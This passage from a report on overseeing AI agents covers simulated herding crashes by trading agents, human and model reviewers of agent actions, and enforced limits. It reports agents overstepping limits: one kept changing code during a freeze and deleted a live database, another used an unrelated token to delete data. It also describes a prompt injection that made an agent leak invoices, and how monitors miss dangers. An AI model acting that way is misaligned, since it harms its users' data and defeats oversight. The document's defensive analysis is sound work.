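| With a second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| With hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| With an order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| With hard limits and an order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. With 400 agents, the headline caused one in every run, whichever model the agents followed. The outside crash deepened to 17.3% without an attacker, but how far it deepened depended heavily on the model. The fall was 10.8% with Gemini's behaviour and stayed at 9.2% with Luna's.

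The exchange pause (Limit Up-Limit Down) keeps a price within a band (5% in the simulation) around its average over the last five minutes, and stops trading if the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds. Trading didn't pause in any of the 300 main runs, because the agents sold over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

The hard limits capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. With only these limits, the price still crashed in 6% of the headline runs because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually sharply within a minute, and it did so without waiting for the model. The freeze prevented the headline crashes with or without the limits.

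When a stop-loss made agents sell at a 3% loss instead of just stopping, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past a 3% loss, so they sold too.

### What drives the crashes

The results follow largely from how fast the agents sell. In the simulation, value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. The price therefore stops falling roughly when

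**fall in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80**

The formula gives a fall of $2.50 for the gradual sale, at 200 shares a second, and $9.17 for the outside crash, at about 733 a second. Both are close to the simulated results. When 14 in 15 of the 400 agents see the headline, they sell 112,000 shares in four minutes, or about 467 a second. That is fewer shares than in the gradual sale, but they are sold more than twice as fast, so the formula gives a fall of $5.83. The rest of the 9.6% fall probably comes from several agents happening to sell 300 shares each at nearly the same moment.

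The assumptions about timing and order size matter most, and some of the crashes disappeared when Wang and Saxena changed them. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, although 400 still did. When agents made decisions at different intervals, from one minute to ten, 400 agents crashed the price in only 13% of runs, and crashing it in nearly every run took 600. Real agents aren't synchronized, and brokers commonly split large orders, so the basic version exaggerates the danger from a given number of agents.

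Varying the agents helped less. With the three models mixed, 200 agents still crashed the price in 92% of runs. Giving DeepSeek agents five different investing styles, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, cut that rate to 4%, but 400 agents still caused a crash every time. Agents with two of the five styles held their shares after the headline, but those with the other three sold enough to crash the price.

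The simulation also assumes that every agent already owns the stock, which can't be true of real accounts. None of the agents can look up whether the SEC has announced an investigation, although many real agents can search the web. The value traders always know the stock's true value and keep buying as the price falls, which makes the simulated market safer than the real one was in 2010, when buyers withdrew.

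The number of agents needed to cause a crash also depends on the size of the market. Wang and Saxena say that their basic market resembles a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. They compare that number to 1% of the agent accounts at Robinhood. But those 1,500 customers would all have to own the same stock, let their agents sell without approval and have them running when the headline came out. Sales of that many small holdings would hardly be noticeable in a stock like Apple's. A small company popular with Robinhood's customers seems a much more plausible target.

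### Evidence that AI traders herd less

Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a classic experiment on herding with language models in place of people. Each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. Traders herd when they ignore their own clue to follow the others. The models relied on their own clues more than people had, so Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. They also found that models could be induced to herd when told to maximise profit, in situations where following the others was the rational choice.

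Alpha Arena, a public trading contest, provides similar evidence. In its first season, one model gained 22% while another, with the same kind of market data, lost more than half its money. The two models can't have made identical trades, but they may still have often bet in the same direction, since different bet sizes could explain some of the gap.

Hansen and Lee's result and the simulated crashes can both be right, because they concern different behaviour. Like Hansen and Lee's models, FARSIGHT's agents react to their own information instead of copying one another, but after the headline they all have the same information. Suppose ten traders each follow a clue that is right 70% of the time. If the clues are independent, about three traders will be wrong on a typical day, and their trades will partly cancel the others'. If all ten get the same clue, they will all be right on seven days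 out of ten and all wrong on the other three. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but with a shared clue all ten traders make them at the same time.

Researchers could settle much of this by giving the same models clues that overlap by different amounts, from not at all to completely, and measuring how far their combined trades move the price. They would also need a comparison with human traders, which FARSIGHT lacks. People sold on the fake Emulex press release in 2000, so it isn't clear that a market of AI agents would have done worse. If the agents followed their own clues but sold together on shared news, a regulator would have more reason to worry about common news feeds than about agents watching each other trade.

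### What the authorities have said and done

Central banks worry mainly about this kind of shared reaction. Breeden said in June 2026 that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress, but that for now trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank of England is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on a project called Logos. It has AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market to find out which design features lead to herding.

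In January, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the description in an April letter and pointed to its tests of herding.

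By November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, sounded more concerned. Its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) says that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, whether alone or in groups, and warns that a failure at one technology provider can disrupt many firms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee considered how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information. Even if every agent worked as intended, they could move deposits and investments so fast that banks and regulators would have little time to react. The committee judged that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited, and said that safeguards should grow with agents' authority.

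American officials have raised similar concerns. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November of herd-like trading and of customers' agents speeding up bank runs. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* also reports that 87% of the Fed's survey contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. Their worries included cyberattacks and a fall in the shares of AI companies, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about herding. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chairman 13 questions about AI trading agents, some of them on correlated decisions and herding, and asked for answers by 31 July.

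Regulators have done more to warn about this risk than to reduce it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has warned that common models and data could make institutions behave alike. Its 12 recommended practices for adopting AI cover subjects such as management oversight, testing and incident reports. These are sensible, but a firm could follow such practices and still sell at the same moment as everyone else. The FCA's plan may help more with cascades. According to Legal 500, the FCA will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, so it could notice the same fault at several firms before the fault caused a crash.

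Breeden also suggested exploring a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The hard part would be deciding when to use it. In the FARSIGHT simulation, the exchange pause missed the headline crashes because its 5% band was too wide to catch a fall spread over four minutes. The freeze that worked reacted to a fall of very roughly 0.2% within a minute, but it also stopped trading when nothing was wrong, between 0.6 and 2.4 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek or Gemini agents. Real prices jump more often than simulated ones, so an equally sensitive freeze in a real market would probably produce more false alarms.

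## Deciding which actions a person must review

A trading halt that triggers too easily stops good trades along with bad ones. A shop that sends every refund request to a clerk has a similar problem, because the agent had already judged 98 of every 100 correctly. The clerk does more good reviewing the requests where a mistake would do the most harm, and the shop can identify those before it hires anyone.

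### Sorting the agent's actions

The deployer should start by listing everything the agent's tools let it do, which is often more than its job requires. For each action it then asks how much harm a wrong one could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how soon somebody would notice. The hypothetical shop's list might look like this:

| Action | Worst likely harm | Can the shop undo it? | When would an error show? | Review |
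|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Very little | Nothing to undo | Usually in the next message | None |
| Refuse a refund | A dispute or a lost customer | Yes, by paying later | Within hours, or never if the customer gives up | Random sample afterwards |
| Pay a refund of up to $150 | $150 | Rarely | Perhaps never | Random sample afterwards |
| Pay a larger refund | Hundreds of dollars | Rarely | Perhaps never | Approval beforehand |
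| Change the address on an order | A thief gets the goods | Until the parcel leaves | Days later | Approval beforehand |
| Create a discount code | Hundreds of sales at a loss | Only for orders not yet accepted | The same day | Approval beforehand |

Approval beforehand suits actions where a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to undo. If a mistake would do little harm but could go unnoticed, a check afterwards is enough, because the aim is to find patterns of mistakes, not to recover one customer's $60. An action needs no review if a mistake would do little harm and somebody would soon notice and correct it. Estimates of harm should include every repeat of a mistake, such as all the sales made with one incorrect discount code.

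Rating actions one at a time can miss harm, because steps that are harmless alone can be harmful together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send her auditor only summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. The shop can catch some of these cases by rating any action that sends data out by the most sensitive records the data came from.

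A rule that tells an agent to ask a person before acting only postpones the decision, so it helps only if the person makes a better decision later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. That group stopped 40% of the overreaching actions, while people who had to approve every action stopped 60%. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133.

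The approval requirement must also cover actions the agent takes with any credentials it holds. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and made a change without the required two-person sign-off. Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

### What the shop's clerks can handle

A proper check took three minutes in the earlier estimates. Suppose a screen that shows the delivery record beside the request cuts this to two. Reviewing all 2,000 daily requests would then take about 67 hours, or about nine people on eight-hour shifts. If one request in ten exceeds $150, one clerk could review just those in under seven hours a day.

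That clerk also saves much more money per hour. Suppose the larger refunds average $250 and the agent's error rate is the same for refunds of all sizes. Then only four of the 40 wrong payments each day are above $150, but they account for $1,000 of the $2,400 loss. If the clerk catches 80% of them, she saves $800, or $120 an hour. Checking the other 1,800 requests equally well would take 60 hours and save $1,120, or about $19 an hour.

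A $150 threshold would also have held all 300 false $400 claims in the earlier fraud example until morning. But a fraudster who discovers the threshold will ask for $149, and 300 such claims would cost $44,700. The shop should keep the threshold secret and randomly select a few smaller refunds to send for approval.

For everything below the threshold, the shop can check a random sample afterwards. If a fault affects a share *f* of decisions and a clerk checks *n* of them, the chance that she sees at least one affected case is

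**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

Checking 100 decisions a day takes three hours and 20 minutes. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, the reviewer has a 63% chance of seeing it within one day, 87% within two and 95% within three. If it affects one decision in 1,000, reaching a 95% chance takes about 30 days. At $60 a case, the shop would lose about $3,600 over those 30 days, which it can probably bear. It couldn't bear the same delay at $10,000 a case, so a person needs to approve actions that could cause rare, expensive errors before the agent takes them.

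Together, approving the larger refunds and checking the sample take ten hours a day instead of 67. Two clerks can do this with time to spare. They'll need the spare time because cases that need a person can arrive all at once, as they did for Waymo's overloaded remote staff. When the queue is full, the large refunds should wait.

These calculations assume that a clerk who sees a wrong payment recognises it.

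### Why reviewers miss errors

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine can do, the less its operator practises the job and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this idea to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026).

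A clerk who decides refunds herself learns which stories and photographs are suspicious. After a year of approving an agent's decisions, she may have lost some of that skill, and a new colleague may never acquire it. Evidence that agents cause such long-term loss is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' accounts of their own work and on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how fast a refund clerk's skill declines.

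The evidence is better for single sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent regularly asked them to approve commands, and once in each session the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

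Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to human approval, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. But even the early figure is far below the 80% assumed in the shop's calculations.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they do read some things closely. Most commands are safe, and after approving 100 safe ones, a person learns that reading the next is probably a waste of time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. Other users switch the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found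 that human review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, some because they faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much that missing context matters. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to review 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

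| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Adding information seems to have helped a lot. The further gain from stating the consequence is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference ran from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The analysis also wasn't registered in advance. Unsafe requests are much rarer in real work than the study's one in two, and people tend to miss a larger share of problems when those problems are rare.

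The times suggest a risk in the shop's budget. A clerk who spends 16 seconds on each request can review all 2,000 in about nine hours. She would seem to be doing the work of nine people, and a manager who counted only completed reviews could not tell that she was hardly reading the requests.

Sending people fewer cases won't necessarily make them more careful. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those that overreached. In another group, a model handled the routine actions and sent people only ten, including all seven that overreached, but they still approved 46% of those seven. Some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that the agent suggested, and they were entitled to approve it. A refund clerk's approvals are easier to grade because she must follow the shop's policy.

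### Checking the reviewers

A shop can measure how many errors its clerks catch by planting known errors among the real cases, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Suppose it adds five a day to the queue of 200 large refunds, which takes the clerk another ten minutes. After 20 working days she has seen 100 planted errors. If she caught 80, her true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%.

The planted cases should copy mistakes the agent has really made, and approving one must not send anyone money. Some should come late in the shift, when the clerk is least attentive. The shop also needs to track how many good refunds she rejects, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Planting may also improve her work by making errors less rare. If 200 cases a day include four real errors, adding five planted ones more than doubles the chance that the next case is wrong.

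The shop can also use the catch rate to correct its other estimates. Dividing the number of errors a clerk finds by her catch rate gives a better estimate of the total. The earlier check of 500 decisions found ten wrong payments, which suggested an error rate of 2%. If that clerk catches 80% of errors, the real rate is closer to 2.5%, or 50 wrong payments a day. The daily sample of 100 is also less likely to reveal a fault than first estimated. For a fault that affects 1% of decisions, the chance of spotting it on the first day drops from 63% to 55% if the clerk catches 80% of the errors she sees, and to 13% if she does no better than Anthropic's testers.

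Another sign of trouble is that review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, especially if hard cases take no longer than easy ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies. Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence them. They can also take breaks, rotate to other work and regularly decide cases without the agent, which should preserve their skill. People who gain from fast approvals should not be reviewers.

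They also warn that such monitoring is a form of surveillance, and that people will focus on their scores once those affect their pay. A clerk who loses money for each planted error she misses may learn to recognise planted errors instead of real ones. It seems wiser to respond to a low score with a break or a change of task.

A shop may also use clerks' approvals to train or score the agent. A tired clerk who approves any decision with a fluent explanation will then reward fluency over correctness, much as the five-star reviews described earlier rewarded generosity.

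### A second model as reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, a second model reviewing commands blocked 89% of the dangerous ones and did no worse late in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of this reviewer.

1. Ordinary rules let safe actions, such as reading a file, through at once.
2. For the rest, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt.
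3. If it wants to block, the model considers the case again and reasons at length before deciding.
4. A blocked agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user allowed, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

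If those rates held for refunds, a second model would flag about 33 of the shop's 40 wrong payments each day, along with eight correct ones. A clerk could check all 41 in 82 minutes. About seven wrong payments would still get through, plus any the clerk approved by mistake.

They probably won't hold, though. Anthropic's reviewer treats the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants, which is reasonable when the user owns the computer. In a shop, those messages come from the customer, who may be committing fraud. A refund reviewer should apply the shop's policy and fetch the delivery record itself instead of relying on the first agent's summary.

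A second model may also make the same mistakes as the agent, even if another company built it, so the shop should test whether it catches the agent's past errors before relying on it.

People and models can also miss the same dangers. Anthropic's figures imply that the model caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and that the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. Some commands presumably look harmless to everybody. Adding one of these testers as a second check would have raised the total only to 943. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. This makes sense when the reviewer is an expert who knows the system and has time to look, but the reviewers in the experiment were very different.

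### Must a person approve every serious action?

Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to review every agent action, and says that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed instead. Mitchell and colleagues point out that testing can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so people have to supervise it while it runs. Wang and colleagues note that some researchers go further and argue that nobody should build the most autonomous agents. A more moderate version of this view would allow such agents but require a person to review their actions where the harm could be severe.

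Breeden's claim, taken literally, is right even for the shop. If a refund takes four steps, the agent takes 8,000 actions a day, and reviewing them all at two minutes each would need 34 people, mostly to check order lookups. Reviewing only the 2,000 decisions would cost $1,333 a day at $20 an hour, so it would pay for itself if clerks caught more than 56% of the wrong payments. The shop would gain $587 a day if they caught 80%, but lose about $1,000 a day if they caught only one in seven, as the testers did.

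The shop can afford to follow the moderate view here too, because few cases are severe. One clerk can review the 200 large refunds. At the same wage and an 80% catch rate, this leaves the shop $667 ahead, slightly better than reviewing everything.

The two sides conflict only where severe actions are also very frequent or very fast, as in driving and some kinds of trading. There a person can only watch, which may not help much, as the case of the safety driver in Tempe shows. Requiring review then amounts to banning the agent. A ban may be right for an agent nobody has tested properly, but a deployer shouldn't avoid that decision by hiring a reviewer who can't review the actions in time.

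For slower work, a person can supervise an agent without approving every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned when it needs watching. Interrupting suits a programming task that runs for 40 minutes, but it can't reverse a refund that an agent issued in four seconds.

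### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, but that duty doesn't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for listed uses, including recruitment, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and critical infrastructure.
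- **2 August 2028** for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The dates are fixed, so a company shouldn't count on another delay. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect for it, they cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses probably covers an agent that decides which customers may borrow money, but it doesn't appear to cover one that refunds purchases, sets product prices or buys shares. Road vehicles mostly come under the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules.

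Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to supply a system that lets overseers understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for problems and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to step in and override or reverse what the system does, according to a summary by Mitchell and colleagues. The deployer must ensure that overseers are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

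*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for putting the duty on providers, because this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard it is to enforce awareness. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides whether a clerk gets 200 cases a day or 2,000. Even a clerk who understands automation bias can approve the last hundred without reading them. The share of errors that reviewers catch would be much better evidence that oversight works than a training certificate.

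Since 2 August 2026, a company that offers a chatbot under its own brand has had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has restricted decisions made entirely by software since 2018 if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Refusing someone a loan can have such an effect, though refusing a $60 refund is unlikely to. European data protection authorities have said that the rule still applies when the human check is only a token one, so it may cover a lender whose clerk confirms every refusal in 16 seconds.

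## Setting limits that hold when the model is wrong

When an agent makes a mistake and no reviewer catches it, only the software around the model can still block the action or limit the loss. An instruction in the prompt can't do this. Suppose the shop's prompt forbids refunds above $100. The model may misread the rule, lose it when the harness shortens a long history, or accept a customer's argument for an exception. If it then requests a $400 refund, the payment system sends the money because it has no access to the prompt.

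### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code. By SaaStr's account, the agent kept changing the code after eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, it deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. The freeze was only a written instruction, and SaaStr says Replit's system offered no way to enforce one.

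On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It found an API token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

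Crane then asked the agent why, and it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model composes such explanations afterwards. One of the rules it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. That rule didn't cover deleting a volume at a hosting company. Whoever writes such rules in a prompt has to anticipate every dangerous action, or rely on the model to recognize that an unlisted one is just as bad. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

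Both companies eventually got their data back. Lemkin recovered his with a feature that the agent had said wouldn't work, while PocketOS had to wait three days for Railway.

### Narrow permissions

A deployer should first limit what the agent's tools can do. An online shop, for example, can build a refund tool that accepts only an order number and an amount, pays only the card used for the order, and never pays more than the order's total price. No customer can then talk the agent into paying a stranger or refunding $400 on a $60 kettle. Fraudsters can still buy something for $400 and claim that it never arrived. The tool will also block some legitimate refunds, such as when a customer has closed the card she paid with, and a clerk has to handle those.

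*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that run computer networks and IT systems. It defines each level of an agent's autonomy by the tools the agent may use to read, the tools it may use to change things, and the checks it can't bypass, and it distinguishes proposing a change from carrying it out. The survey finds much better evidence for agents that read and diagnose than for agents that make changes, so a deployer who is unsure about an agent can start by letting it read records and draft changes.

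Permissions fail when a credential can do more than its owner thinks. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and says he had no idea it could delete data and that Railway offered no narrower kind. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the right kind existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Railway's ordinary tokens can be limited to one account, workspace or project, while Crane wanted to limit which actions the token allowed. A token for staging alone should have prevented this deletion, but a token for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete live data.

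A deployer can test whether a limit holds by using the agent's own credentials to attempt a forbidden action on something nobody needs. It should also search every file the agent can read for other credentials, because the agent at PocketOS used one that nobody had given it.

### Separate accounts

Replit had kept test data and live data in the same database, which SaaStr says it never suspected. In a post reproduced by NDTV (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The company began separating test data from live data that weekend. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database and the published app uses another, so the agent can damage test data without affecting customers.

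Separating test systems from live ones prevents the agent from repairing live data even when it has the right answer. Test data may also lack the unusual cases that cause trouble in real use. Separation fails if a live credential is stored on the test side. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent used a token to get out of it.

For the shop, separation means giving the agent its own login and its own bank account for refunds. The separate login lets the shop tell the agent's payments from a clerk's and cut the agent off without stopping the clerks. The separate account prevents the agent from paying out more than the balance, as with Robinhood's separate trading accounts. But ordinary refunds come to $120,000 a day, as much as the fraudsters took in the severe case, so a balance large enough for a normal day would still let them take the full amount. If the bank tops up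 the account automatically, the balance no longer limits what the agent can pay out.

### Caps on each refund and each hour

A cap on each refund keeps a misplaced decimal point from causing a large overpayment, but it also sends large legitimate refunds to a clerk. It doesn't limit the number of small refunds, so the shop also needs a cap on the total refunded.

Refunds average $5,000 an hour. In the severe case, fraudsters collected $120,000 in a night with 300 claims of $400 each. Suppose the payment software now caps refunds at $7,500 in any hour. Refunds can then exceed the average by at most $2,500 an hour, or $30,000 over twelve hours.

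The $30,000 figure assumes that the software pays honest customers first and that nights are as busy as days. But the software can't identify honest customers, so false claims that arrive first could use up the whole $7,500 cap every hour, or $90,000 over the night, while honest customers wait. And if honest refunds drop to $1,000 an hour at night, the cap leaves room for $6,500 of false ones an hour, or $78,000 over twelve hours.

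The shop can fix most of this by setting the cap at 1.5 times the normal total for that time of day and, if the agent hits the cap, keeping it stopped until a clerk has looked at the payments. A fraud that reaches the cap then doesn't start again an hour later.

Fraudsters who stay just below the cap never trigger it. The table shows how many false claims fit into $2,500 an hour.

| Size of each false claim | Claims per hour | Claims over twelve hours |
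|---|---|---|
| $149 | 16 | 192 |
| $60 | 41 | 492 |
| $20 | 125 | 1,500 |

If they kept this up around the clock, they could take $60,000 a day, or 25 times what the shop loses to ordinary errors. A second cap over a longer period catches this because ordinary ups and downs partly cancel out over time. Suppose that every hour averages $5,000, with a standard deviation of $800. Honest refunds would then reach $7,500 in about one hour in 1,100, or roughly every seven weeks. If the hours vary independently, the standard deviation over 24 hours is

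**√24 × $800 ≈ $3,900**

A cap of $132,000 on the last 24 hours is therefore about three standard deviations above the normal $120,000, much like the hourly cap. It allows only $12,000 of extra payments, so fraudsters taking $2,500 an hour would reach it in about five hours. A fraud of ten claims a day would still be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, and only the clerk's random sample could find it.

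Caps block the most legitimate refunds when an unusual event leads many customers to make honest claims at once. If a kettle turns out to be dangerous and 500 customers return it on the same day, the extra $30,000 in refunds will exceed the cap and stop the agent. A manager needs a quick way to raise the cap, and the agent must not be able to use it.

Caps can also fail through bad bookkeeping. If the count restarts on the hour, the agent can pay $7,500 at 2:59 and another $7,500 at 3:01. If several copies of the agent run at once, two may each see $400 left and spend it. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, argues that a signed permission can't prevent this by itself, and proposes that software reserve the money in a shared record before each payment. His document is one vendor's draft, not a standard. Documentation from the payments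 company Dakota describes another mistake. When a customer cancelled an agent's spending permission and issued a new one, the count of past spending restarted at zero, giving the agent a fresh budget.

A cap is also useless if no software enforces it, as with Knight's $2 million limit.

### Limits that a payment network enforces

A company whose agent buys things can have a bank or card network enforce the limits. The simplest method is a virtual card, a separate card number that draws on the buyer's account but has its own spending limit and expiry date, and in some cases works at only one shop. Visa has built similar controls for agents. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that buyers can set dollar limits, restrict the types of seller or choose to be asked for approval, and that Visa loads these settings into its network. According to PaymentsJournal,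 Visa's system checks that the agent is within the buyer's limits before it passes payment details to the seller.

A card limit says little about what the buyer wanted. The signed instructions in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), called mandates, are meant to add this. When the buyer is away, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out these steps:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate with the buyer's conditions, such as a kettle for up to $100.
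2. The buyer reads and signs it on a screen that no language model controls.
3. The agent finds a kettle, and the seller signs the final basket.
4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that basket, using a key that the open mandate names.
5. The seller checks the basket against the buyer's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment. Ordinary software has to make both checks.

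AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. If planted text on a web page takes over the model, the agent still can't raise the $100 limit, because changing it would invalidate the buyer's signature.

These mandates can't verify that the agent chose well. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification that works with AP2, has software check the amount, the payee and the seller. It includes the product's name, brand, colour and size only for information, so the kettle with the wrong plug would still pass.

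The signature also can't show that the buyer read what she signed. The agent drafts the conditions, so if it misunderstands her and she approves them after a glance, she has signed conditions she didn't intend. Verifiable Intent's existing conditions describe the purchase itself and not the circumstances, such as whether a trading venue is open, so a draft published through the IETF, an internet standards body, proposes new ones.

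Another weakness is that AP2 relies on the agent not to make several purchases with one permission, even though the protocol is designed to treat the agent as untrusted. It forbids the agent to present another open mandate unless the seller or payment company has rejected the last one. The payment company should keep its own record of used mandates so that this limit doesn't depend on the agent.

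Strict limits make the buyer miss some good purchases. If she caps spending at $100, the agent can't buy a $95 kettle with $6 delivery. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that a seller can also require her to return and confirm a vague request. Concert tickets may sell out before she does.

Most deployers can't rely on mandates yet. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure login, is still developing common specifications from Google's and Mastercard's work. In July 2026, *AP2*, a tracker by the software vendor Lumar, listed adoption as "early pilots". A virtual card carries less information than a mandate, but ordinary shops already accept it.

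### A delay before the irreversible step

Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but its API, which programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's support forum, the customer antjanlaban reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API command on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the website. Railway added the same delay to the API after the PocketOS deletion, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

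Deployers should put the delay at a point every instruction must pass through. A delay on the shop's refund screen won't affect an agent that sends its instructions straight to the payment system.

Delays inconvenience people who intended the action. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer complains that he can't install a replacement volume because the old one still counts towards his storage limit. He had no way to speed up the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw the volumes still listed, assumed the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent could easily do the same, so the tool should return "queued until Thursday at 3 p.m." instead of reporting success.

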